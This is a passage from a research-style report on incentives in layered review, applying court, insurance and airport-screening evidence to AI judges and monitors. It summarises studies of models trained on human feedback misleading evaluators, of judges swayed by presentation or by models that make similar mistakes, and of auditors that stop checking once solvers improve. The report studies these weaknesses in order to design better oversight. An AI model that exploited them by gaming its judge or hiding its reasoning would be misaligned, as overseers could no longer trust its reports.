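| Reading, reward model trained on general preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, reward model trained on this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy hardly changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so carelessness doesn't explain the difference. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

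Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, that the training program had cut the reading passages so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. The reward model received the question, the two possible answers and the model's argument, but none of the passage, so it could only reward arguments that sounded right.

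Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. They concluded that the missing text explained the original result. But when they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance without the decline seen in the original set-up. The newer model or the reasoning step may therefore account for part of the difference.

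They found that about 30% of the programming problems had also lost part of their text, but they did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They accept that training on human feedback can give a model an incentive to mislead people, but object that this experiment gives little evidence of how often ordinary training has that effect.

The evaluators in the original study had the passage, so the finding that the trained model fooled them more often still stands. But the cause may have been a grader that had never read the passage, rather than human approval itself. A careful developer would try to avoid that mistake, but a meta-judge that reads only the judge's written reasons has much the same limitation.

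## Whether the higher reviewer checks the evidence or the presentation

A lower reviewer who wants a judgment to survive has to work on whatever changes the higher reviewer's mind. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checker in the insurance office reads the whole file. A sound decision then survives 90% of the time and an unsound one 30%, however the handler words the covering note. Being right raises the chance of survival by 60 percentage points, and polishing the note doesn't change it. If the checker instead reads little except the note, a sound decision survives 90% of the time with a polished note and 70% with a plain one, and an unsound decision 80% and 60%. Polishing the note now raises the chance of survival by 20 points, and being right raises it by only 10.

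A checker may also lean toward the verdict already on file. If the checker upholds 97% of sound verdicts and 90% of unsound ones, the handler has little reason to guess what the checker thinks. But almost any verdict will get through, including one reached carelessly or for a bad reason.

### How much a prior verdict sways people

US appeals courts affirm roughly 90% of the decisions they review, according to Edwards (2019) in *Why Appeals Courts Rarely Reverse Lower Courts*. This could mean that trial judges are usually right. *The Futility of Appeal* (2005) considers other explanations, including which cases litigants choose to appeal, the judges' politics, and psychological biases in favour of the status quo.

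Court records can't settle the question, because nobody has an independent list of the wrong decisions. Edwards therefore ran an experiment with law students and political science majors, and randomly assigned who had won in the lower court. The lower court's decision significantly affected who won the appeal, though it should not have mattered to anyone who considered only the merits. Edwards estimates that this "affirmation bias" may inflate affirmance rates by as much as 7%.

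At 7%, the top of Edwards's range, the bias would prevent about two in five of the reversals that would otherwise happen. Without it, a 90% affirmance rate would fall to about 83% or 84%, and reversals would rise from 10 in every 100 appeals to 16 or 17.

Some of this deference may be reasonable, since a real trial judge's verdict is evidence and the standard of review often protects it. Participants who didn't know that chance had picked the winner may have reasoned the same way. Students also may not behave like appeals judges, as Holste and Spamann's review suggests.

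In real courts, panels have increasingly favoured trial judges from their own party, especially since 2000, according to Cohen and Dehejia. A trial judge can do little about this favouritism but can rewrite an opinion.

### How people check an AI system's answers

People who review AI systems often know the system's answer before they start. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a language model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and recorded how their confidence in its answers changed as they checked them. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, so most participants knew little about the subjects.

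In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, first alone and then after a conversation with the model. The model's answer was right on three of the four. The average probability participants gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81%. Checking helped them somewhat, since the odds they gave to that answer typically grew about 4.5-fold when it was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. But in the 192 cases where the model was wrong, participants reached the right answer only 72 times, and in 20 of those the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. Their final accuracy was 71%, lower than the 75% they would have reached by accepting all of the model's answers.

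Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. The odds they gave to the model's preferred answer then grew about 2.9-fold, compared with 5-fold for the other participants. They were also right more often when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without, a difference that could be due to chance.

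The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, which were right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received questions that GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

After doing their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, even the wrong ones. Informative research, properly weighed, should have lowered their confidence in wrong answers on average. Recchia and colleagues suspect that confirming any of the claims leading up to a conclusion made people surer of the conclusion. The effect persisted even when later participants could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The list of questions didn't help either, perhaps because many of them weren't useful. Experts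 thought only about 40% would lead a non-expert to anything useful.

Misleading websites could be part of the cause, since the questions GPT-4 got wrong may also be ones on which it is easy to find bad information. Seeing GPT-4's answers did not make people less accurate on average. Ten people who did the research without them averaged 73%, about the same as the 106 who saw them. But the ten people's scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106, most of whom scored close to GPT-4's own 75%.

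If people do judge answers this way, a model could win their approval by surrounding a doubtful conclusion with true statements that are easy to confirm. The researchers did not vary how many such statements an answer contained, so their study doesn't show how well this would work. Hiding the first verdict from the reviewer is one possible remedy, discussed below.

### Telling poor judgment from suspicion

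A model may give an AI judge both its answer and a procedural trace, an account of its steps that may not match what it actually did. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested whether detailed traces make AI judges gullible and found that they made some judges more suspicious instead.

They used signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from its readiness to approve. Let H be the share of wrong answers the judge rejects and F the share of right answers it rejects. Then

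sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A higher d′ means the judge is better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge rejects readily if c is negative and approves readily if c is positive. The table shows four invented judges that see equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

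| Judge | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | c | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 84% |
| Suspicious | 98% | 50% | 2 | −1 | 74% |
| Lenient | 50% | 2% | 2 | +1 | 74% |
| Less able | 74% | 26% | 1.3 | 0 | 74% |

Three of these judges are right 74% of the time, but only the last is worse than the balanced judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Replacing that last judge with a better model would make sense. The suspicious and lenient judges need a different threshold.

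### What a longer account of the work does to an AI judge

Chen and colleagues built 19 tasks from real restaurant reviews. In one, a user wants a French restaurant in Nashville with low prices, good food and good service. An assistant recommends either a restaurant that meets all three criteria or one that is too expensive. At least one review always reveals the problem. Five AI judges had to accept or reject the recommendation. The researchers changed only the trace and whether each review named the restaurant it described.

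The table gives the average results for reviews without names. The longest trace included a specific claim to have rechecked the criterion that the bad recommendation violated.

| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 80% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 75% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Check of every criterion | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
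| The same, plus the claim of rechecking | 100% | 60% | 70% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The judges caught nearly every bad recommendation whatever the trace claimed, and 98% of the time they named the criterion it had violated. Accuracy fell because they also rejected more good recommendations. The researchers calculated that the few extra errors caught would justify this only if missing an error were about 15 times as bad as rejecting a good recommendation.

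The effect came mainly from three of the five judges. One of them, a Qwen model, rejected 58% of good recommendations when shown no trace and 96% when shown the longest one. It reported almost the same confidence when it wrongly rejected a recommendation (94 out of 100) as when it correctly accepted one (95), so its confidence scores didn't help identify the wrong rejections. The rejection rates of two Claude models rose much less, from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, and neither trend was statistically significant.

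Missing restaurant names caused part of the problem. About 60% of the wrongful rejections cited uncertainty about which restaurant a review described. Adding the names eliminated this objection and, with the longest trace, cut the Qwen model's rejections of good recommendations from 96% to 65%. With the names but no trace, the model rejected only 25%, so a detailed account still did a lot of harm. Some judges seemed to require positive proof of every criterion and treated anything unproven as false.

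A model whose work goes to one of the three susceptible judges therefore does best by leaving out the detailed account. With unnamed reviews, this would raise the average approval of good recommendations from 40% to 61%. Training against such a judge could teach a model to stop describing its checks, which would make its work harder for anyone else to audit. By contrast, in the contract-review system that Wahi described, adding a stock passage to the start of every explanation sharply raised the pass rate.

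Chen and colleagues always gave the AI judges the evidence against each bad recommendation, and did not test errors that take investigation to find. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI judges are immune to a confident account of bad work.

### How senior agents use their subordinates' work

When several AI models share a long task, a senior agent often turns the others' reports into the final decision. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, tested eight models in this role in three settings: a court, a scientific conference and a parliamentary inquiry. They wrote the subordinates' material in advance so they could change one part and see how that affected the decision. Each model did the tasks once with basic instructions and once with a reminder of its duties.

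In the court setting, the senior agent wrote rulings in 120 US Supreme Court cases. The researchers inserted a false statement into one lawyer's arguments, usually about what the lower court had decided, but left the official record correct. Only 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%) repeated the falsehood. The true rate may be lower, because human annotators confirmed only 5 of the 15 instances they examined. But the models may have avoided the falsehood because they remembered the cases, not because they checked the record.

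Only 9% of rulings corrected the false statement with basic instructions, and 25% did with the reminder. A lawyer who tried this would therefore rarely succeed, but would also rarely be embarrassed by a correction.

The models did worse when they had to weigh opinions. For the conference setting, Xie and colleagues had a model write four new reviews for each of 118 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Three were generic and argued against the conference's actual decision. The fourth supported that decision and discussed the paper in detail. An agent playing the area chair read everything and made a recommendation, and another playing the program chair made the final decision.

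With basic instructions, the program chair followed the generic majority 48% of the time. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3, which ranked third of the eight models on a general capability index. The conference's decision wasn't necessarily right. Models that read only the paper disagreed with it 31% of the time, so the reviews account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. Removing the numerical scores made little difference. In a smaller test, the program chair followed the generic side 28% of the time when that side outnumbered the other two to one, and 62% of the time when the ratio was four to one.

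Detail also swayed the program chair. When two detailed reviews faced two generic ones, the chair favoured the detailed side more often than it would have after reading only the paper, by 17 percentage points when the detailed reviews supported the conference's decision and by 20 when they opposed it. Detailed reviews deserve some extra weight because they contain evidence from the paper, but a reviewer with a weak case could evidently make it more persuasive by citing more of the paper.

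Reminding the agents of their duties reduced how often they followed the generic majority, from 48% to 28%. It also reduced how often they followed a majority that had written detailed reviews and agreed with the conference, from 99% to 91%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a general reluctance to side with majorities.

In the inquiry setting, an agent playing a committee chair wrote a report based on witnesses' evidence. The researchers attached two limitations to certain claims, such as a small sample or a restricted time period. When the chair cited these claims, it left out both limitations 47% of the time with basic instructions and 33% with the reminder. A witness who had hedged carefully could therefore sound as certain in the report as one who had exaggerated. These figures are better for comparing models than as absolute rates, because three human annotators' estimates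 of the loss ranged from 14% to 85%. The study did not test whether reports cite exaggerated claims more often, which would give witnesses a reason to exaggerate.

### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

The conference setting had two layers of review, but the second changed almost nothing. With basic instructions, the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases in which the generic majority opposed the conference's decision. The program chair may have deferred to the area chair's recommendation, or read the same material and reached the same conclusion.

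Agreement is good evidence only if the two reviewers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each of them gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right.

| Their mistakes | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 68% | 94% |
| Partly shared | 84% | 86% |
| Identical | 100% | 80% |

As the reviewers' mistakes become more alike, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. If lower reviewers are scored on how often they agree with a superior, one who shares the superior's mistakes scores higher than an equally accurate one who doesn't. A team that chose an AI judge by how often it agreed with a meta-judge would tend to pick one that makes the same mistakes as the meta-judge, even if no judge had adapted to it.

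Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. They started from a formula that compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with what we would expect by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the middle row of the table, this is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. Their own measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each answer.

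They then had nine AI judges mark 39 models' answers to difficult questions without giving the judges an answer key. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this could be because accurate models resemble accurate judges, so the researchers adjusted for accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the same questions. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 but remained statistically significant for every judge. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions and the Llama model 51%.

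Using a different model as the judge therefore doesn't guarantee an independent opinion, and neither does using a more capable one. Goel and colleagues found, across 130 models, that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. These results are correlations. To prove that similarity causes the higher scores, researchers would need to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable. The judges also date from 2024 and are much weaker than today's models.

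### Judgments that are hard to check

A higher reviewer is more likely to rely on presentation when it can't easily judge the substance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a task where the substance is hard to judge: choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The best model agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. Guessing would match the researchers on 46 pairs on average, with a standard deviation of about five, so the best model's score of about 55 is only weak evidence of skill.

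The test measures agreement with researchers' preferences and has no independent check on whether the research would have succeeded. Baig and colleagues had the researchers discuss their disagreements before revising their scores, and kept only the labels that researchers felt strongly about. The discussion may have brought out better arguments, or some researchers may have given way to others. One reader of *TASTE* also objected that the judges had too few resources to form a considered opinion. A model with a low score may therefore have different taste from the researchers, but not necessarily worse taste. Even so, a laboratory that used one of these models to review proposals would have little assurance that it was judging them on their merits.

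### Whether lower reviewers exploit these weaknesses

None of these experiments gave a lower reviewer the chance to adapt. The winners in Edwards's lower court were chosen at random, Chen and colleagues produced their traces from a template, and Xie and colleagues fixed the subordinates' material in advance. The results show what a higher reviewer would reward, but not that any lower reviewer has learned to supply it. Models trained on approval do learn to suit the judge that scores them, but most of those models were answering questions, not reviewing other models' work.

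In *What Trial Judges Want (and Don't Want) in Appellate Opinions*, Lebovits (2023), a New York trial judge, reports that appeals judges like to suggest ways for trial judges to "armor" their opinions against reversal. He summarises one appeals judge's published advice, which includes not misrepresenting important facts, keeping a professional tone about far-fetched arguments, and deciding a case on a preliminary issue where possible, even if the case raises compelling questions. Getting the facts right makes a ruling better, while a professional tone mostly affects how it reads. Stopping at a preliminary issue gives the appeals court less to overturn, though many judges would also regard it as proper restraint.

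Lebovits thinks a moderate fear of reversal makes judges careful, but too much makes them reluctant to commit to conclusions. Such a judge may write as if the case were close while privately believing that one side had a much stronger case. The judge reaches the same verdict but understates their confidence in it to protect the ruling on review. Lebovits draws on experience and conversations with other judges, and doesn't estimate how many do this.

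## Rewarding the lower reviewer for being right

A judge who understates their confidence to protect a ruling and a claims handler who refuses a claim they believe is valid are both responding to what the next reviewer will think. An organisation can weaken this incentive by basing part of a reviewer's score on whether they were right. It doesn't have to check every case, but it may have to check more of them, or attach more money to each check, than a manager would guess.

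### How many cases need an independent check

The reviewer in the original example is 80% sure that an answer is wrong, but sees only a 30% chance that the superior will call it wrong. Suppose the firm scores a share ρ of cases by an independent check and the rest by agreement. A match earns 1 either way, and the reviewer can't tell in advance which cases the firm will check. The average pay is then:

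- 0.8ρ + 0.3(1 − ρ) for reporting "wrong"
- 0.2ρ + 0.7(1 − ρ) for reporting "right"

Subtracting the second line from the first shows that honesty pays better when

0.6ρ > 0.4(1 − ρ)

The left side is the gain from honesty on checked cases, and the right side is the loss from honesty on unchecked cases. Solving for ρ gives ρ > 0.4, so the firm would have to check more than 40% of its cases.

Few firms could afford that, but they can give more weight to the cases they check. If a firm checks 5% of cases and counts each one w times as much as an unchecked case, the condition becomes 0.6 × 0.05 × w > 0.4 × 0.95, so w has to be about 13.

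The answer depends heavily on how sure the reviewer is. The table uses the same superior as before, who catches 35% of wrong answers and marks 10% of right ones as wrong.

| Reviewer's confidence that the answer is wrong | Chance that the superior says "wrong" | Share of cases to check, at equal pay | Weight on each check, if the firm checks 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 34% | 27% | 7 |
| 80% | 30% | 40% | 13 |
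| 65% | 26% | 61% | 30 |
| 55% | 24% | 84% | 100 |

A scheme that keeps reviewers honest about clear mistakes may therefore do nothing for close calls. Heavy weights also make pay depend on luck. With a weight of 100, a reviewer's income would depend on the few close calls the firm happened to check.

The firm needs so many checks only because it still pays for agreement on the other cases. If it paid a flat amount for those, the right side of the condition would be zero, and any chance of a check would make honesty the better choice. The firm would still need enough checks to make careful work worthwhile. Suppose reading a file properly takes effort that the reviewer values at 0.05 and raises the chance of being right from 50% to 80%. The reviewer will read it properly if 0.3ρ is more than 0.05, so the firm has to check more than one case in six.

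In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyse a similar scheme for students who grade one another's essays. Teaching assistants regrade a random share of the essays, and the student graders earn a fixed reward for the rest. Gao et al. report that such a system worked well over three years in a large class.

### Where the known answers come from

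Often the easiest independent check on a decision is to wait and see how it turns out. Forecasters in the tournament that Chang and colleagues studied later learned whether they had been right. In many jobs, though, some decisions prevent anyone from finding out. A lender sees which approved borrowers fail to repay, but never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid. A loan officer scored on repayments can therefore protect that score by refusing every doubtful applicant, unless the lender randomly picks a few of the refused applicants and lends to them anyway to see whether they repay.

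Random deep re-examination avoids this problem because the firm chooses which cases to re-examine regardless of how they were decided. An insurer might send a surveyor to one flooded house in fifty, including houses where the handler refused the claim. The surveyor needs better evidence than the usual checker has. If the usual checker rereads the same file for longer, the firm spends more but still scores handlers on whether the checker agrees with them.

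A firm can also plant cases whose answers it already knows. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, has mixed images of known quality into the work of people who check image quality. Planted cases have to look like real work, but they cost little once somebody has made them, and they can cover mistakes too rare to turn up in a random sample.

### Planted guns and bombs at airports

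Airports have the most experience with planted cases. A system called threat image projection adds an X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, and records whether the security officer notices. The officer learns the answer at once. The European Union requires extra training for officers who miss too many, and some airports tie rewards or penalties to the results.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted threat images that 728 officers at a European airport had seen over four years. Officers who did better on the planted images were also more likely to catch testers who tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint, so the images did measure the skill the airport cares about.

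However, measuring one officer reliably takes many planted images. About 100 gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers and the rest was chance, but only if the images were hard enough for officers to miss more than a tenth of them. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally above 0.9, when a score has consequences for the individual. By the formula they use, reaching 0.9 would take nearly 390 images. The airport planted a threat in 2.9% of bags, so an officer would have to screen about 13,000 bags to see that many.

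The study doesn't test whether planting threats makes officers more accurate, which would require a comparison with officers who saw none. There is good reason to expect that it does, because laboratory research has found that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, as they become more willing to say that nothing is there. Real bombs almost never appear, so planted ones give officers practice and a reason to keep looking. But the field evidence better supports using planted threats to measure officers' accuracy than to improve it.

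The usual score also leaves out false alarms. It counts only the share of planted threats that an officer detects, so an officer could raise it by flagging more bags. Some systems avoid this by inserting images of whole bags, including harmless ones. An insurer that planted only fraudulent claims would similarly teach its handlers to refuse more claims.

### When reviewers can spot the planted cases

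In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 airport officers rate a random sample of 600 planted images. The officers thought that 24% showed visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed an unrealistic situation, such as a gun on top of a small purse that could have hidden it. They thought 34% had at least one of these problems.

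An officer who notices such flaws may start looking for them instead of for weapons. The officer's score would rise, but he or she would be more likely to miss a real gun, which has no such flaws. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the system still serves its purpose because officers found two-thirds of the images realistic. Calling an image unrealistic in a study is also easier than spotting it in a few seconds at a busy checkpoint.

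Planted cases that reviewers can recognise also weaken the incentive to be honest. A reviewer can answer those truthfully and match the superior on the rest, so only the planted cases that reviewers can't tell from real ones count toward ρ. If the firm plants 5% of cases and reviewers can spot a third of those, the weight on each planted case has to rise from about 13 to 19. The firm may not notice that it needs to raise the weight, because the spotted cases also make its reviewers look more accurate.

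Somebody also has to look at the results. In 2016 GAO, the US government's audit office, reported that some airports had not been sending their results on planted images to the national database as required, partly because of incompatible software.

### Arranging a violation to test the monitor

Airport officers, quality checkers and AI judges are hard to reward for being attentive, because no one else can tell whether they were. In *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, Rahman (2012) proposes a contract that makes monitors responsible for their monitoring, even when their observations are private and take effort to make.

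An earlier version, by Rahman (2010), explains the idea with a restaurant. Ann, the owner, employs Bob to count the till each night and tell her if it doesn't match the bills. If she pays a bonus for one answer, whether that's a mismatch or a match, Bob will give that answer without counting. A flat wage removes his reason to lie but also his reason to count. So Ann secretly takes money from the till on some nights. On those nights she pays Bob only if he reports a mismatch, and on other nights only if he doesn't. Bob now has to count the till to know which answer will earn his wage.

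The formal model has a worker, Friday, and a monitor, Robinson. The employer usually tells Friday to work but occasionally tells him in secret to slack off, and pays Robinson for correctly reporting whether Friday worked or slacked. If μ is the chance that Friday is told to work, Robinson earns 1/μ for correctly reporting work and 1/(1 − μ) for correctly reporting slacking. With μ at 0.9, these payments are 1.11 and 10. If Robinson always reports "worked" without looking, he earns 1 on average. Looking earns him 2 on average but takes effort worth 1, so he does equally well either way, and slightly higher payments would make looking the better choice.

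Like the weights on rare checks, the payment for catching a staged violation grows as the employer stages fewer of them. If one in a hundred is staged, the payment is 100. Rahman acknowledges that real payments have limits, so an employer can't make staged violations as rare as it would like. The employer also loses Friday's work when it stages a violation, but Rahman suggests it could avoid this by asking him to do something harmless instead, such as changing the colour of his socks.

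Ann's deal can discourage Bob from reporting theft if her waiters also steal from the till. He earns his wage for reporting a mismatch only if Ann took the money, so if the waiters steal more often than she does, he does best to keep quiet about every mismatch, including hers. This doesn't happen in the formal model, because Friday's own pay keeps him from slacking off unless he is ordered to. Outside the model, Ann would do better to score Bob only on nights when she knows what was in the till, including some when nothing was missing, and to pay him a flat wage on the others.

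The contract also depends on secrecy. If Friday tells Robinson what his orders were, Robinson can collect his pay without looking. Rahman has a version in which Friday gains nothing by telling the truth about his orders, but it can't stop Robinson from paying him for the information. Strulovici (2021), in *Learning and Corruption on Monitoring Chains*, is more pessimistic about chains in which each monitor watches the one before. If neighbours in the chain can make a corrupt deal to avoid a punishment, and nobody has an ethical motive, monitoring is impossible unless rewards or punishments are unlimited.

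### Scoring reviewers against one another

Sometimes nobody knows the right answer, and nobody can create a test case with a known answer. Peer prediction methods are designed for this situation. They score each person's report by how it relates to other people's reports. The simplest kind rewards agreement, so it has the faults described earlier. More sophisticated versions reward only agreement beyond what chance would produce.

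One version takes how often two reviewers agree about the same case and subtracts how often one reviewer's report on a case matches the other's report on a different case. Suppose half of all answers are wrong and two reviewers judge them in one of three ways.

| What both reviewers do | Agreement on the same case | Agreement on different cases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call every answer right | 100% | 100% | 0 |
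| Judge honestly, each with 80% accuracy and unrelated mistakes | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Call the longer half of the answers right and the rest wrong | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The subtraction removes the reward for giving the same report every time. But the reviewers can still get a larger reward than they would for honest reports if they base their reports on something easy to see that has nothing to do with quality.

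Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that this problem is general. If people can see more than one thing about a case, no method that relies only on their reports, without advance knowledge of how those reports should be distributed, can guarantee that honesty earns the group the highest reward. If the honest answer takes effort and the superficial one doesn't, everyone will prefer the superficial one in some situations. In layered review, the superior's known opinion can serve as the superficial answer, just as length can. If a firm rewarded handlers for agreeing with each other instead of with the checker, they might still all report what they know the checker thinks.

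In the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The method rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Suppose 30% of reviewers call an answer wrong, but the average prediction was 15%. "Wrong" is then twice as common as predicted and earns a bonus, while "right", at 70% instead of the predicted 85%, loses points. A minority can therefore earn more than the majority. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do.

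Prelec's guarantee requires an unlimited number of participants. Later versions of his method work with small groups, but many of them also pay people for accurately predicting one another's reports, and a group that has settled on a superficial rule can do that perfectly.

Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested whether people take advantage of this. Each online player secretly received a sweet from one of two houses, which gave out different mixtures, and then told a clown which kind it was. In one version, three players played 20 rounds together under a peer prediction rule. They earned an average of $0.91 each per round if all were honest, but $1.50 if all claimed to have M&M's. By the end, players in about 46% of the games were all claiming M&M's, and players in only about 5% had settled on honesty.

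The researchers then changed the payments so that unanimous claims earned $0.15 and honesty earned $0.50. Unanimity nearly disappeared, but no game settled on honesty. When players received a flat $0.90 whatever they said, and couldn't see anyone else's claims, two-thirds told the truth in every round. Being honest took no effort beyond looking at a sweet, whereas a claims handler has to read a long file and might not do so for flat pay.

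Gao, Mao and colleagues, however, describe a survey in which psychologists admitted to more questionable research practices when the truth serum determined their reward than when it did not. This suggests they answered more honestly, although nobody knew what they had really done.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown prove that combining peer prediction with independent checks takes at least as many checks as using the checks alone and paying a flat rate for unchecked cases. This holds for every peer-prediction method they knew of that fits their conditions. As in the ρ calculation, if the unchecked cases reward people for going along with the group, the checks have to overcome that reward, and flat pay creates no such reward. They count only the cost of the checks and assume that the trusted graders' errors don't lean either way. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) argues for peer prediction because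 hiring one expert can cost much more than hiring several ordinary workers. It rates methods on a scale from 0, which is no better than paying people at random, to 1, which is as good as checking every task against the truth.

### Peer prediction with language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied peer prediction to AI models. A small model, called the expert, estimates how likely it is that one model would give a certain answer. It then reads a second model's answer to the same question and estimates again. The second model's score is the improvement:

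score = log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer)

The expert doesn't have to know which answer is right. It only has to notice that one answer makes another less surprising.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer prediction scores. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. It also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary AI judge. In separate tests, AI judges did worse than chance at recognising deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked even when the size difference was more than 100 times.

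The scores in the training experiment came from four copies of the same model, only one of which was instructed to deceive, so an answer that helped predict the others was usually honest. If most of the copies had shared a false belief, the same formula could have rewarded it. Qiu and colleagues say their proofs cover a model that deceives alone, but not a group that colludes. False answers may be rewarded even without collusion, because Goel and colleagues found that models share mistakes.

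### Why punishing errors can put the auditor out of work

So far this report has considered the reviewer's incentives separately from those of the person or model under review. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when both parties adapt. A solver answers questions, and an auditor model decides which answers to send for further examination.

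The solver receives a reward r_A unless an examination finds its answer wrong, in which case it receives the lower amount r_M. It also gets a benefit Ω from giving a persuasive wrong answer, which represents the way ordinary training can favour confident guesses. If the auditor examines a share p of answers, honesty is better for the solver when

p(r_A − r_M) > Ω

The auditor gains r_catch for each error it catches, loses r_fp for each false alarm, and pays r_audit for every examination. If a share h of the solver's answers are honest, auditing is worthwhile when

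r_catch − r_audit > h(r_catch + r_fp)

The more honest the solver becomes, the harder this is to satisfy. Once there are few errors to find, the auditor does better to stop looking, and the solver can then go back to guessing. The only balance is a mixed equilibrium, in which each side is indifferent between its two options:

h = (r_catch − r_audit) / (r_catch + r_fp)

p = Ω / (r_A − r_M)

The solver's penalty appears only in the formula for auditing, and the auditor's rewards appear only in the formula for honesty. The table uses invented numbers, with Ω = 0.5, r_audit = 0.2 and r_fp = 0.25.

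| Gap between the solver's reward and penalty | Auditor's reward for a catch | Share of answers audited | Share of honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 64% |
| 4 | 1 | 12.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 3 | 25% | 86% |

Doubling the penalty gap halves the amount of auditing but doesn't change how honest the solver is. To get more honest answers, the developers have to reward the auditor more for catching errors.

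Models in training don't generally converge on this equilibrium. They adjust gradually, so a developer who keeps changing the rewards may be able to hold them near a better state in which the solver is honest and the auditor rarely has to act. Agarwal and colleagues tested this with two copies of a 7-billion-parameter coding model. The solver wrote a program or declined to answer. The auditor then wrote a test meant to expose a bug, or stayed silent. The rewards were based on an independent check, which used known tests to see whether the program worked. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had recently worked well.

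Wrong attempted solutions fell from 61.9% of all samples to 28.6%. With fixed rewards they ended at about 60%, and training the solver alone left them at 62.2%. Under one of the fixed schemes, the auditor stopped checking as the solver improved, as the theory predicts, and partway through training it was staying silent 99.7% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues ran each scheme only once, so some of the difference could be luck. Much of the improvement also came from the solver declining to answer. On 400 new programming tasks, its wrong attempts made up 57% of samples, compared with 84% under a fixed scheme, but it solved fewer tasks overall. The solver was usually right to decline, since 99% of its programs failed when the researchers forced it to attempt the new tasks it had declined.

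Even so, the solver scored worse on the new tasks by the researchers' measure of value. That measure gives 0.5 for a wrong program that the auditor catches and only 0.1 for declining to answer, so a bad guess can score higher than honestly declining. The experiment also gives more evidence about the solver than about its reviewer. Replacing the final auditor with the earliest one lowered the average value on the original kind of task only from 0.213 to 0.176, while replacing the final solver with the earliest one lowered it to 0.085.

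### When the final judge is predictably wrong

Most answers don't come with tests that settle whether they are right. For these, Agarwal and colleagues propose having a judge check every answer the auditor flags and a random share ρ of the unflagged ones. The judge could be a person, a debate between models or another evaluator. The draw happens in secret after the auditor has decided, so the auditor can't keep all the solver's errors from the judge by never flagging anything. If the judge finds an error in an unflagged answer, both the solver and the auditor can lose points.

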